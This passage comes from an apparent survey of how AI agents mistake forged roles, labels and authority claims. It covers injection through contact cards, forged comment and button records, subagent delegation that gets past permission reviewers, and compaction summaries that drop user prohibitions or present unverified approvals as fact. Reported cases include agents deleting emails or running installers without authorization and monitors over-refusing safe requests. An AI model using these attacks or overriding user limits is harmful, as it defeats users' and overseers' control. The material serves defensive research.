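The measures so far concern where a turn came from. A provider can also limit how much a false turn can achieve, by ranking the history low. Kariyappa and Suh use this order:

> system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool

Under this ranking, an invented turn in which the assistant agreed to ignore a rule can't override the user's latest message or a system message that contains the rule. OpenAI's Model Spec goes further and gives assistant messages no authority. If the model follows the ranking, either rule should weaken the instruction-like planted text that did the most damage in stored histories. In Kariyappa and Suh's own tests, models followed the ranking less often as conversations grew longer, and a client can supply a long history.

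A ranking doesn't help if the client can choose the labels. A visitor to one of the vulnerable websites could put his text in a system message, and a model that applied the ranking correctly would put that text first.

Ranking instructions also doesn't stop an invented result of the Hill Court staff check, because the result contains no order to override. The developer's own rule tells the model to rely on that result, so the server has to run the check itself and put the result in a part of the context that the resident's client can't write to.

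### What a signed transcript proves

*VCT* (2026) proposes a system designed to protect a whole conversation, including its visible text, when either the user or the server may try to cheat. The system adds each question and its answer to a verifiable record together, only after the server has returned the answer. It is meant to stop a user from inventing context to blame the server for an answer, and a server from altering what the user wrote. It also addresses altered exports and devices that show different versions of the same conversation.

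Such a record would rule out most of the false turns a client can write now. If it shows that the model agreed to something, the model did agree.

But the record authenticates only the words in the conversation, and an authority claim is about the person who typed them. If a user writes that she is a police officer, a perfect transcript proves only that someone using that account sent the sentence. If the model replies that it has verified her, the transcript proves only that the model sent that reply. Qwen really did tell a stranger that they belonged to its development team, and a signature on that reply would not have affected whether it was true.

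## Sender names and labels that outside text can imitate

A message can have the correct role and still contain the words of several people. When the Hill Court assistant searches the mailbox, all the results arrive in one tool message, and only the From lines inside it indicate who wrote which email.

Before an email reaches a model, it is a record with separate fields. The mail program stores the sender's address separately from the body, so nothing in the body can change the address. To pass the email to the model, a program has to write the fields one after another as a single text. The sender's name is then part of the same text as the body, and a body that resembles the start of another email may look like one. Control tokens don't prevent this, because they mark only where the tool message begins and ends, not the divisions inside it. The problem remains even if the mail server has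 confirmed every address.

### A contact card in OpenClaw

*Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, a report by the security company Imperva, describes a flaw of this kind in OpenClaw, the agent from Okta's test. When a user shared a contact card with OpenClaw, it wrote the contact's name and number between angle brackets inside the user's message. An angle bracket in the contact's name could end the label early, making the rest of the name look like something the user had typed. The user would not notice, because the messaging app displayed only the first part of a long name.

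In Imperva's tests, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the planted text and ran a program from a server the researchers controlled. Contact files and the labels on shared locations had the same weakness.

The same instruction failed when hidden in a picture. The Hacker News (2026) gives training as the likely reason, because models have seen many attacks through pictures and few through contact cards. The contact text also appeared to be outside its label, which may have mattered. Imperva tested one model and reports no success rates, so its results don't show why the two attacks differed.

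According to its release notes, OpenClaw (2026) moved the text of contacts and locations out of the message body in version 2026.4.23 and into a fenced block of data marked as untrusted. OpenClaw claims only that this limits such attacks. The block is still text in the same context, so the protection depends on the model treating it as untrusted.

According to its documentation page *Prompt injection*, OpenClaw puts boundary markers around text from outside sources and strips out text that spells out the control tokens of common downloadable models. The developers caution that the stripping closes one specific gap and doesn't replace limits on who can write to the agent and what it can do.

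Imperva found similar patterns in other assistants but does not name them. It points out that no standard governs how programs turn a contact card or a location into text for a model.

### How a parser and a model read punctuation

OpenClaw's new block uses JSON, a common format that puts quotation marks around names and text values and braces around each record. If an email body contains a quotation mark, the program that writes the JSON adds a backslash before it, which programmers call escaping. A conventional parser reads JSON by fixed rules, so it treats the escaped mark as part of the body as long as both programs follow the same rules.

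A language model doesn't apply those rules. It has learned from examples what records look like, and it can mistake an escaped quotation mark for a real one. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models with 157 cases based on emails, comments, calendars and web pages. The models answered simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment. The researchers planted text in a field that a stranger could write to, and counted the attack as successful if the model gave the planted answer about a field that the stranger could not write to. The table gives the success rates in percent.

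| Model | JSON records | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3 | 93.3 |

The web agents the researchers examined do not escape any punctuation, which may explain the higher rates on web pages. The six models date from the second half of 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

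Attacks on JSON records worked even when the planted punctuation was wrong. The success rate on GPT-5.2 stayed between 35.8% and 43.3% when the researchers replaced the quotation marks with other characters, even dollar signs. The overall shape mattered more, since planted text that looked like a complete record worked at the rates in the table, while stray fields that formed no valid record worked 11.8% to 20.0% of the time. As with roles, models seem to identify structure largely by how much the text resembles the real format.

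Choi and colleagues call this attack agent data injection and distinguish it formally from planted instructions. Let I be the instructions, T the data that the agent's own software produces, U the data that outsiders can write, and A the attacker's text, which arrives inside U. When a planted instruction succeeds, the model M replies almost as if A were one of its instructions:

> M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

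In agent data injection, it replies almost as if A were part of the trusted data:

> M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

The agent therefore continues the user's task but relies on false facts. In Zhang, Bertran and colleagues' refund case, the buyer gave a false amount in his own evidence, whereas in agent data injection the false statement appears to come from someone else.

### Forged authors, buttons and checks

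Choi and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on working products. They targeted the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and the web agents Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser.

- A user asks a coding agent to apply a fix that a project's maintainer recommended on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A stranger's comment contains what looks like a second comment under the maintainer's name, and the agent runs the command in it.
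- A user asks a coding agent to review a proposed change and accept it if it is safe. The proposal's description contains what looks like the record of an earlier step, in which the agent fetched the code and found it harmless. The agent accepts the real change without reading it.
- A user asks a web agent to summarize product reviews. The agent identifies each button on the page by a number, and one review contains what looks like an entry for a harmless button with the number of the "Buy Now" button. The agent clicks it and places an order.

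The researchers do not report how often these attacks worked on the products, so the rates in the table apply only to the models. The button attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because Atlas gives each element a random identifier instead of a sequential one. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, but his team had not heard of any fix. The outlet knew of no use of the attack outside research.

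Most of these products ask for the user's approval before a risky step, but these prompts gave little protection. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click an element without identifying the element or giving a reason. The coding agents displayed their reasoning, but that reasoning relied on the forged comment or check, so it read like a sensible explanation of a routine step. Approval helps only if the person learns something the model did not supply. A developer who opened the discussion on GitHub would see who had really written the comment, but would then be doing part of the agent's work. Choi and colleagues based this criticism on the content of the prompts and reported no test with users.

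### Defenses against forged data

Defenses against planted instructions helped little. In a simulated office and banking test, an agent built on GPT-5.2 followed planted instructions in 0.2% of 935 attacks, but forged data succeeded in 49.1% of 108. A filter trained to detect planted instructions recognized none of the 108 forgeries. A second model, which checked whether each action matched the user's request, allowed 94 of them, because the actions did match. Three other defenses did better:

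| Defense | Forged data succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting each tool | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

The random tag is a small credential. While the agent is running, a program generates six random characters, adds them to the name of each field, and tells the model to trust only fields with those characters. A comment that a stranger posted last week could contain the right characters only by luck.

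On the simple questions about JSON records, the tags lowered the attack's success rate to 0–3%. The rate stayed that low even when the researchers put the correct tag in the planted text, so the tag's secrecy can't be the only reason it helped. Secrecy mattered much more on web pages, where no attack succeeded without the right identifier but 60–100% succeeded with it.

In the office and banking test, the attacks that got past the tags mostly added an item to a list, such as an extra payment in an account's history. The agent included the payment in the total even though the payment had the wrong tag. An ordinary program would have rejected the item, so the weak point was how the model checked the tag.

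Removing every character that might pass for punctuation also stopped nearly all the attacks on JSON records. But it lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary questions from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%, because links and file paths need those characters.

When the user's rule depends on a single field, a program can apply it while the fields are still separate. If a user wants only the maintainer's advice, the software can give the model only the comments by that author. The stranger's comment then never reaches the context, whatever it imitates. Filtering is harder when the user wants the best suggestion from anyone, since the model has to read every comment.

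### Software that assigns the wrong role

In the attacks described so far, the software gave the tool message the right role, and the model misread its contents. Software can also assign the wrong role to a whole piece of text, and then even a model that ranks roles perfectly will follow the wrong person.

OpenClaw also treated the topics and descriptions of Slack channels as system input, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. Version 2026.2.3 fixed this, but group names and participants' labels still entered system prompts until version 2026.4.23.

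In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in harnesses for coding agents. A harness is the software that builds a model's context, runs its tools and carries out its actions. Sometimes an agent hands part of a job to a subagent, another run of a model with its own context. The harness writes the delegated task into that context as a user message. If the main agent took the task from a file that a stranger wrote, the stranger's words then have the same rank as the user's.

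Let origin(*c*) be the level at which a piece of text *c* first reached a model, and assigned(*c*) the level the harness gives it in a later context. He and colleagues call the result instruction privilege escalation when:

> assigned(*c*) > origin(*c*)

The model receives the text and its assigned level, but not its original level.

In one experiment, Codex, running GPT-5.5, read a file with instructions to start a server whose code openly allowed outsiders to run commands on the machine. Codex recognized this and refused. When the file instead led Codex to delegate the task to a subagent, the subagent started the server. The two cases differed in context as well as role, since the subagent had a fresh context without the file.

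The permission reviewer gives clearer evidence that the role mattered. This second model reads the conversation and blocks risky actions that the user did not request. The delegated text included a statement accepting the risks. The reviewer rated the action as high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action", even though the user had approved nothing.

He and colleagues then tried to achieve 13 harmful goals, such as deleting a database, on six harnesses. They first used three known attack methods that left the planted text in the tool role, with up to ten attempts each. None of the methods achieved any goal on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi. The best result was seven of the 13 goals, on Gemini CLI. Some of these attacks imitated a real user message, and Kimi's model identified the imitation as an attack.

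With delegation, the researchers achieved all 13 goals on all six harnesses, again within ten attempts. They also achieved all 13 on the three harnesses that had a permission reviewer, where the older methods achieved none. Single attempts succeeded 31.7% of the time on Claude Code and every time on Codex. Most failures came before the text gained the user's rank. Once it had that rank, the attack succeeded more than 86% of the time on every harness.

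The comparison somewhat favors the new attack, because the researchers designed a separate version for Claude Code, whose model was more resistant to direct requests to delegate. Attackers can also use goals and scheduled tasks that an agent has written, which harnesses store and later send back as user messages. In four tests of these features, the researchers again achieved every attack goal.

A model can still refuse to follow mislabeled text because of the action it describes. He and colleagues also planted text in a subagent's standing instructions, which rank above user messages. When those instructions openly described the harmful action, Claude Code carried out none of the 13 goals, while the other five harnesses carried out between 7 and 13. When the instructions only pointed to a separate file that contained the harmful code, all six harnesses carried out all 13 goals.

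This failure is the reverse of role confusion, because the model correctly reads a label that is wrong. As with the Telegram account in Okta's test, training the model to follow the ranking more strictly would not help and could make it more obedient to the stranger.

Harnesses differ in the role they give even ordinary files. Codex presents a project's AGENTS file to the model at the user level, while Kimi and OpenCode place it above the user's messages.

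### Labels on messages between agents

Agents can also send each other tasks through a standard called Agent-to-Agent (A2A). A2A identifies the sender in the connection's technical header, not in the message, so the model learns who sent a task only if the receiving software adds a label identifying the sender to the model's context. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) measured how much such a label helps.

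In Han's experiment, an attacking agent asked a target agent to install a tool that would send out a decoy secret file. The target ran in three harnesses (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Hermes), each with five models from Chinese companies, so the Claude Code results do not describe Anthropic's models. A weak label was one line identifying the message as having come through A2A. A strong label named the sender, marked the message as untrusted, and came with an explanation in the system prompt. In some runs, the attacker added a line claiming that the message came directly from the user.

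The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model did not refuse the request, out of 100 runs for each figure.

| Harness | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Weak label, forged line | Strong label, forged line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84 | 69 | 28 | 86 | 23 |
| Claude Code | 74 | 42 | 13 | 49 | 52 |
| Hermes | Not given | 72 | 34 | 71 | 52 |

Strong labels helped considerably in every harness when the attacker did not forge the source. One false line about the source removed most of that benefit in Claude Code and about half in Hermes, but made no clear difference in OpenClaw. In the forged runs, the context contained both the software's true statement about the source and the attacker's false one, and the model had to choose between them. Han could not determine why OpenClaw did better, because the harnesses differ in many ways. The attacker used only one fixed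 line, and an attacker who adapted it might succeed more often.

The absolute figures are unstable. When Han repeated an earlier unlabeled test on OpenClaw, attacks obtained the decoy file 73% of the time, up from 35%, possibly because providers had updated their models. In a smaller test that mixed unlabeled and weakly labeled runs on one day, the unlabeled agents still did worse.

The agent's own memory had more influence than any label. In a test using only DeepSeek V4 Pro, Han gave the model a note saying that an earlier task of the same kind had either succeeded or failed. The share of runs in which the model did not refuse was 40.0% without a note, 81.2% with a note of success, and 6.2% with a note of failure. In Claude Code with the strong label, a note of success raised this share from 10% to 80%. These notes were unlabeled. In the earlier study that Han builds on, the model refused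 every time when a label marked such notes as untrusted.

Han compares a source label to an email header, which a sender can forge, and concludes that the label becomes evidence only when something outside the text authenticates the sender. The receiving software already had some evidence of the sender's identity, because the attacking agent connected with a valid credential. The software could have rejected the claim that the message came from the user without relying on the model, but it would still have had to determine what another agent may request.

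## How summaries and handoffs turn claims into facts

Han's tests suggest that a short note in an agent's own memory can influence the agent more than any label on an incoming message. Agents write many such notes. When a conversation nears the limit of the model's context window, the harness has a model summarize it, discards the original and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. Agents also write notes when they hand work to one another. A model that later reads a note usually doesn't have the original text, so if the note omits that nobody checked a claim, the model can't find that out.

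Suppose the Hill Court assistant consists of four programs, each built on a language model. The resident of flat 12 writes that the building manager has approved giving her the telephone number of flat 9. Her claim might change as follows:

1. The proposer, which plans actions, writes: "Send flat 12 the number of flat 9. UNVERIFIED: the resident says the manager authorized this."
2. The summarizer writes: "The manager authorized sending flat 12 the number of flat 9. Verification not available."
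3. The memory program stores: "Send flat 12 the number of flat 9, as authorized."
4. The monitor, which approves or refuses each action, reads only the stored note and approves.

Nobody planted an instruction, and each note looks like a reasonable shortening of the one before. But the first note records that the resident made a claim, while the last presents the claim as fact, which is the distinction Lampson and colleagues drew. If somebody had called the manager and confirmed the approval, the memory program could have stored the same sentence. The monitor therefore can't tell whether anyone confirmed it, just as a chat assistant can't distinguish an officer from an impostor who copies her message.

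### Approval with and without the "unverified" mark

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how much the lost mark changes the monitor's decision. The main test used 40 workplace actions that are acceptable with real authorization and risky without it, such as giving a contractor temporary access to company data. Each monitor judged every action under four conditions:

- the note made no claim about authorization;
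- the note said that the planning agent asserted the action was authorized, and marked this "UNVERIFIED";
- the note said only that the action was authorized;
- the note said that the action was authorized, and marked this "VERIFIED".

The table gives approval rates in percent for six of the eleven monitors. For the downloadable models, the rate is the average probability the model assigned to approving.

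| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The first four monitors were much more cautious when they saw the mark, and approved most of the actions when it was removed. They approved the bare claim about as often as the claim marked "VERIFIED", so they treated a note that didn't mention a check as if someone had done one. The mark gave no protection with Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B, which approved nearly everything that came with a claim.

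The bare claim also lacked the attribution to the planning agent, so Hu tested the wording separately on three monitors. Attribution alone was a weaker safeguard than labeling the claim unverified. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the actions when the note called the authorization "requester-reported" and 16% when it used "UNVERIFIED". A note therefore needs to record that nobody checked a claim, as well as who made it.

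Hu wrote the 40 actions, but the claims also affected approval of requests from two existing safety tests. An unsupported claim that a supervisor had authorized the request raised average approval from 15.6% to 29.8% for harmful prompts and from 53.0% to 73.5% for unsafe agent actions.

The mark also made monitors refuse more legitimate requests. Llama-3.1-8B approved 70% of 16 routine requests when the mark was absent and 40% when it was present. The mark made the model more cautious in general without improving its ability to tell risky requests from safe ones.

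The nine downloadable monitors in the main test are small, with at most 14 billion weights, and like GPT-4o-mini they date from 2024. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is much newer and had the largest shift, so age can't be the whole explanation. Hu did not test the strongest models of 2026, and their rates could be quite different.

### Where the mark disappears

Hu tested how often ordinary shortening hides the fact that an authorization was unchecked, using 60 summaries and 250 memory notes from small models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 separately judged whether a reader could still tell. The summaries lost this information 10% to 13% of the time, and the memory notes lost it from 36% of the time for Mistral-7B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama had kept it in all 12 of its summaries, so a model that preserves this information in one task may drop it in another.

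Hu also ran a full pipeline, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B summarized each note, Qwen2.5-7B shortened it for memory and a third model acted as the monitor. The table shows the monitors' decisions, in percent, on the original marked note and on the note that came out of the pipeline.

| Monitor | Risky actions approved, marked note | Risky actions approved, pipeline | Safe requests refused, marked note | Safe requests refused, pipeline |
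|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 81 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 67 | 47 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 57 | 100 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-14B approved no risky action while the mark was present, but only because it refused every request, including the safe ones. The pipeline made overly strict monitors too permissive.

A more faithful summarizer helped only a little. When Hu replaced Qwen2.5-1.5B with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of notes that kept some wording about the status rose from 59% to 98%. Approval of risky actions fell by only about ten percentage points, to 48% with Qwen2.5-7B as the monitor and 43% with Qwen2.5-14B, and the sample was too small to be sure of even that improvement. Llama's summaries often put the authorization in the main clause and the caveat at the end, as in the second step of the Hill Court example, and the monitors gave the caveat less weight.

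Repairs to the text were also unreliable. When Hu added an "UNVERIFIED" tag to the end of 15 notes that no longer showed whether authorization was verified, approval fell by 15 to 27 percentage points, depending on the monitor, but remained between 41% and 69%. Hu also tested an instruction to accept only verified authorization. With this instruction, losing the verification status did no harm in the two larger Qwen2.5 models but did more harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Llama refused many requests whose authorization was marked as verified.

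### Lost prohibitions and invented tasks

A summary can also, in effect, grant permission that nobody has claimed to have. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until told. Before compaction, the agent deleted no emails in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the user's instruction to wait. When the researchers repeated the instruction in their next message, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13.

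Newer models lose such rules too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. Although the summary prompt included an instruction to keep any constraints that should persist, Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

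In 44 real coding sessions, the summaries kept 81% of the constraints users had set. They lost only 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of the rules about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules. An agent can also recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule the user typed may exist only in the conversation.

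Summarizers also add unsupported content. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, wrote using OpenClaw's compaction prompt. For each entry, another model judged whether any of the content came from a tool's output or the previous summary. It found no such source for about 18% of all entries and 68% of those listed as tasks still to do. These figures overstate the problem, because the judge tended to miss real sources and counted entries that only repeated the user's request as unsupported.

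The agents' failures are stronger evidence. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent caused the failure by carrying out a specific entry in the summary, and only four of those entries had support. One user asked an agent to send a friend the movie titles that the friend had requested. The summary recorded the task as sending the movie list, so the agent sent every title. After compaction, an agent can't tell which entries record its own observations and which the summarizer inferred.

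### Harnesses that flatten the history

An attacker can exploit compaction if the harness discards the message roles before it calls the summarizer. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) compared nine open-source coding harnesses. Four give the summarizer a list of messages with each role in a separate field. The other five flatten the conversation into plain text and put a label, such as "User", before each message. They don't alter the same label when it appears in a file or web page, so outside text can imitate a user's message, much as a contact's name could in OpenClaw.

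Dabirsiaghi placed the same forged user approval in text that the agent had read, then ran each harness's summarization prompt and history format on three models, five times each. Another model judged whether each summary recorded the approval as coming from the user.

| Harness | What the summarizer receives | Forged approval recorded as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| pi | Plain text | 15 of 15 |
| opencode | Plain text | 15 of 15 |
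| Aider | Plain text | 15 of 15 |
| OpenHands | Plain text | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | Plain text | 13 of 15 |
| Codex | Separate role fields | 0 of 15 |
| Gemini CLI | Separate role fields | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen Code | Separate role fields | 0 of 15 |
| Continue | Separate role fields | 0 of 15 |

The summarizers in the first five harnesses were working as intended, since their summaries are supposed to include what the user has asked for and approved. In a separate test on pi, summaries attributed the approval to the user 87% of the time with the forged label and 6% of the time without it. In the harnesses with separate role fields, the planted text sometimes reached the summary too, but it was described as part of a document.

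The contrast is strong evidence that flattening caused these failures. It doesn't show that separate fields are always safe, because the attack relied on a label that has no function in those harnesses. An attack designed for them might work better, since Ye and colleagues found that models sometimes judge who is speaking by style, even when the markers are correct.

Dabirsiaghi also ran the complete pi program with GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent read a web page containing the forged approval, inspected the installer that the page recommended, and declined to run it. After compaction, the user sent a neutral message asking what came next, and the agent ran the installer in three of six sessions. In five comparison sessions, where the page lacked the forged approval, the agent never ran the installer after compaction. In one of the three sessions where it did, the summary kept the agent's security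 concerns but added that the user had approved the installer. There were too few sessions to give a reliable rate, but the results show that a summary can undo a correct refusal.

### Checking a summary against the record

Some false claims in a flattened history are easier to detect than others. Dabirsiaghi wrote transcripts in which an agent had inspected a program, found problems and refused to run it. He inserted false statements into them, attributed to the user, the agent or a tool. GPT-5.6 Terra's summaries included the conflict between the supposed verification by the agent or a tool and the real inspection. But most summaries recorded the forged user approval as genuine, because nothing in a transcript shows that a user did not approve something.

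The agent ran the program in only one of 50 runs, because the record of the inspection usually survived. But the inspection was unusually thorough, and Dabirsiaghi had written it for the test. In a transcript without such an inspection, nothing might contradict a false tool result.

No summarizer can recover what the user wrote from flattened text, but the harness still holds the original messages with their roles. Dabirsiaghi used those messages for a check in ordinary code. After the summarizer finishes, the code compares each statement attributed to the user with the user's messages and with the outside text. If a statement resembles the outside text more closely, the code relabels it as having no known source.

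This check caught 77% of the forged approvals and wrongly relabeled 2% of 324 genuine statements. A stricter setting caught 82% but wrongly relabeled 9%. Requiring an exact match with the user's words relabeled 72% to 100% of the genuine content, because good summaries paraphrase. Adding a rule against injected instructions to the summarizer's prompt stopped only 13% to 25% of the forgeries on the same data.

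The genuine statements came from only four sessions, and nobody has tested the check against an attacker who adapts to it. Dabirsiaghi expects that text written to resemble the user's wording would probably get through. The better remedy is to keep the roles in separate fields. A smaller change is to escape the labels in outside text before flattening, but the evidence for it is indirect because the test on pi removed the label instead of escaping it. Choi and colleagues found that models can treat escaped punctuation as if it were unescaped, so escaped labels might still mislead some summarizers.

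### Status stored outside the text

Hu recommends that agent systems attach the status of an authorization to the specific claim as structured data, and that the monitor read this data directly. A structured format isn't enough if the data is in text that a summarizer rewrites. In one of Hu's tests, Qwen2.5-7B preserved the unverified status at least 85% of the time when it was in a JSON field and at most 25% of the time when it was in prose. Llama-3.1-8B preserved it 10% of the time in JSON and every time in prose.

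The software therefore has to store the status where no summarizer can change it. At Hill Court, the record for the resident's claim could be:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Claim | The manager has approved giving flat 12 the number of flat 9 |
| Source | Message from the account of flat 12 |
| Checked by | Nobody |

The summarizer could still shorten the claim in its own notes. But before the assistant gave out a number, an ordinary program would look up the record and stop the action because nobody had checked the approval. The wording of the summary would not affect the decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents keep track of evidence, proposes a fuller record that would also include when a program wrote the entry, how the entry has changed and whether it conflicts with others. The survey calls this kind of provenance for memory underdeveloped.

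Hu did not build such a system, but two smaller experiments support keeping the information separate. Wang and colleagues had a program extract the user's constraints and append them to each new summary. This preserved over 90% of the constraints, while ordinary summaries preserved an average of 17%. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) describes a test in which compaction dropped the record of which sources an answer rested on. When the software retrieved the full record from a separate ledger, the model gave exactly the right answer in all 40 trials. It did equally well when the software turned the record into ordinary sentences, so the improvement came from retrieving the complete record, not from its format.

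Structured data can still mislead when it passes from one company to another. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, consider an agent that passes on a score for how likely an action is to match what the user wanted, while the conversation behind the score stays with the first company. The second company can trust the score blindly, try to judge for itself without the conversation, or ask for the conversation, which would reveal the user's private messages. They argue that a bare score is worse than nothing if the recipient trusts it, because it looks like data that somebody could check.

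That is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the word "VERIFIED" raised the same problem in Hu's test. It led most monitors to approve nearly every action, although the notes contained no evidence that anyone had checked. Any agent that can write a note can write that word. Abbas and Xu advise that nothing a model writes should be able to change a user's identity, and the "Checked by" field at Hill Court needs the same rule.

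## Whether models can judge a claim from context

The record at Hill Court, with nobody named under "Checked by", stops the assistant from acting on a bare claim. Most conversations have no such record, and a model still has to answer a person who says she is a nurse or an officer. It can compare her claim with the rest of its context and with what it learned in training. That comparison can bear on three questions:

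- Is the claim consistent with what the model knows?
- Is it likely, given the setting?
- Is it true?

Suppose a user tells the Hill Court assistant that he is Peter Lane, the building manager, and needs the number for flat 9. If the developer's system message names the manager as Ruth Adler, the claim contradicts it. If the message gives no name, the claim is consistent with it but may be unlikely, since a manager would normally have his own list of residents. If the message names Peter Lane, the claim is consistent and somewhat more likely, but it may still be false, because every resident knows the manager's name.

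Context can disprove a claim of authority if the claim conflicts with a reliable record, but it can't prove the claim, because a careful impostor's claim will match the record too. The record has to be up to date and one that the sender could not have written. What a model learned in training is often out of date, so a manager who took the job last month can truthfully claim a role that a model trained last year associates with someone else.

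### What models catch

Models do well with a bare claim when the user asks them to verify it. All five assistants in Abbas and Xu's developer test rejected the claim at first. But a model can also accept a claim without saying so. Abbas and Xu distinguish strong false authentication, in which a model states that it has confirmed the user's identity, from weak false authentication, in which it only answers as though the claim were true. For example, a model could decline to confirm that someone is an administrator and two replies later explain what "your administrator account" can do. Models are most likely to answer correctly when asked directly for verification, so the five rejections are little evidence about weak false authentication.

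Agents that can consult files can do more to judge a claim. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5 on 120 cases in which an agent doing office work in a simulated company comes across planted text in an instruction file, an email or a web page. With the same harness, the attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time against Sonnet and 75.0% against GPT-5.1, with the other three in between. The paper also describes attacks that failed while the test was being designed, which show what the agents check.

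The researchers' first emails openly asked for credentials, and the agent flagged them regardless of the apparent sender. A later email, which seemed to come from the team's treasurer, asked the agent to change a payment setting to a plausible new value. The agent checked five files in the workspace and found that they all gave the same value, which differed from the one in the email. It therefore treated the email as a familiar type of fraud in which a last-minute change comes from a single source. The researchers then planted the false value in one file and cited that file in the email. The agent noticed that this file differed from all the others and rejected it.

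Web pages did no better at replacing a figure that the agent already had. The researchers made twelve versions of a page with slightly wrong data, each more polished than the last, and none fooled any model. The agents had local files with different values and preferred those.

The comparison with files is a real check because it uses something the attacker had not written. The reaction to open requests for credentials is a weaker check because it depended partly on vocabulary. When the researchers replaced the security terms in planted instruction files with ordinary office language, several attacks went from never succeeding to always succeeding, even though the information at stake was just as sensitive.

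### Five sources that agreed

The email attack succeeded on the fifth design. The researchers planted a fraudulent routing number, which directs a payment to a particular bank, in two sets of meeting notes, an audit trail, a list of payees and a reminder email from a trusted colleague. The notes presented the change as a routine update that the team had discussed weeks earlier. The agent made the same comparison as before, found that all five sources agreed, and accepted the number.

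One attacker wrote all five sources that Wei, Zhang and colleagues call independent, so they were not independent. Two sources are independent if, when a claim is false, its appearance in one does not make its appearance in the other more likely. Agreement between sources is strong evidence only to the extent that they are independent.

Suppose that a genuine change of bank details would appear in all five records. An impostor who has to deceive a different record-keeper each time has a one-in-four chance with each, so he gets the false number into all five with a probability of 0.25⁵, or 1 in 1,024. But there is also a probability *c* that he can write to all five records himself. Then:

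> P(all five agree | the change is false) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.25⁵

The likelihood ratio of the agreement is 1 divided by this number. The table shows how this ratio affects the confidence of a recipient who starts out 1% sure that the change is genuine. All the figures are invented.

| Chance that the impostor can write to all five | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the change is genuine |
|---|---|---|
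| 0 | 1,024 | 91% |
| 1% | 91 | 48% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 9% |
| 100% | 1 | 1% |

Even a 1% chance that one person wrote all the records removes most of the value of their agreement. If *c* is that chance, the ratio can never exceed 1/*c*, so adding sources barely helps. At 1%, five agreeing records have a ratio of 91, and a thousand would have at most 100. A recipient who wants stronger evidence has to find a source that the same person is less likely to control.

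The agent in the experiment was in the situation described in the last row but behaved as if it were in the first. Nothing in the files' text could have corrected this mistake, because text doesn't reliably show who can edit a file. The software that stores the files may have that information. If a harness passed it to the agent, the agent could count the people who could have written the sources instead of counting the sources.

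Records kept honestly have the same weakness. In many offices one person enters a number and everyone else copies it, so the same typing error can appear in five files.

The successful attack also needed much more access than the failed ones. The benchmark's rules give the attacker one channel, and an outsider who can only send email could not have written the audit trail or the list of payees. The agent's comparison worked against such an outsider in the attempts the researchers describe, but it would fail against an employee or anyone who had taken over a shared folder.

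### A colleague's name

Agents also compare the sender of a message with the people they have read about. In a separate experiment with Sonnet 4.6, Wei, Zhang and colleagues tested eight cases, each with an email that tried to extract five decoy secrets. The agent leaked all 40 secrets when the sender's name matched a colleague named in the workspace files, and 19 when the researchers replaced the names in those files with job titles and left the attack unchanged.

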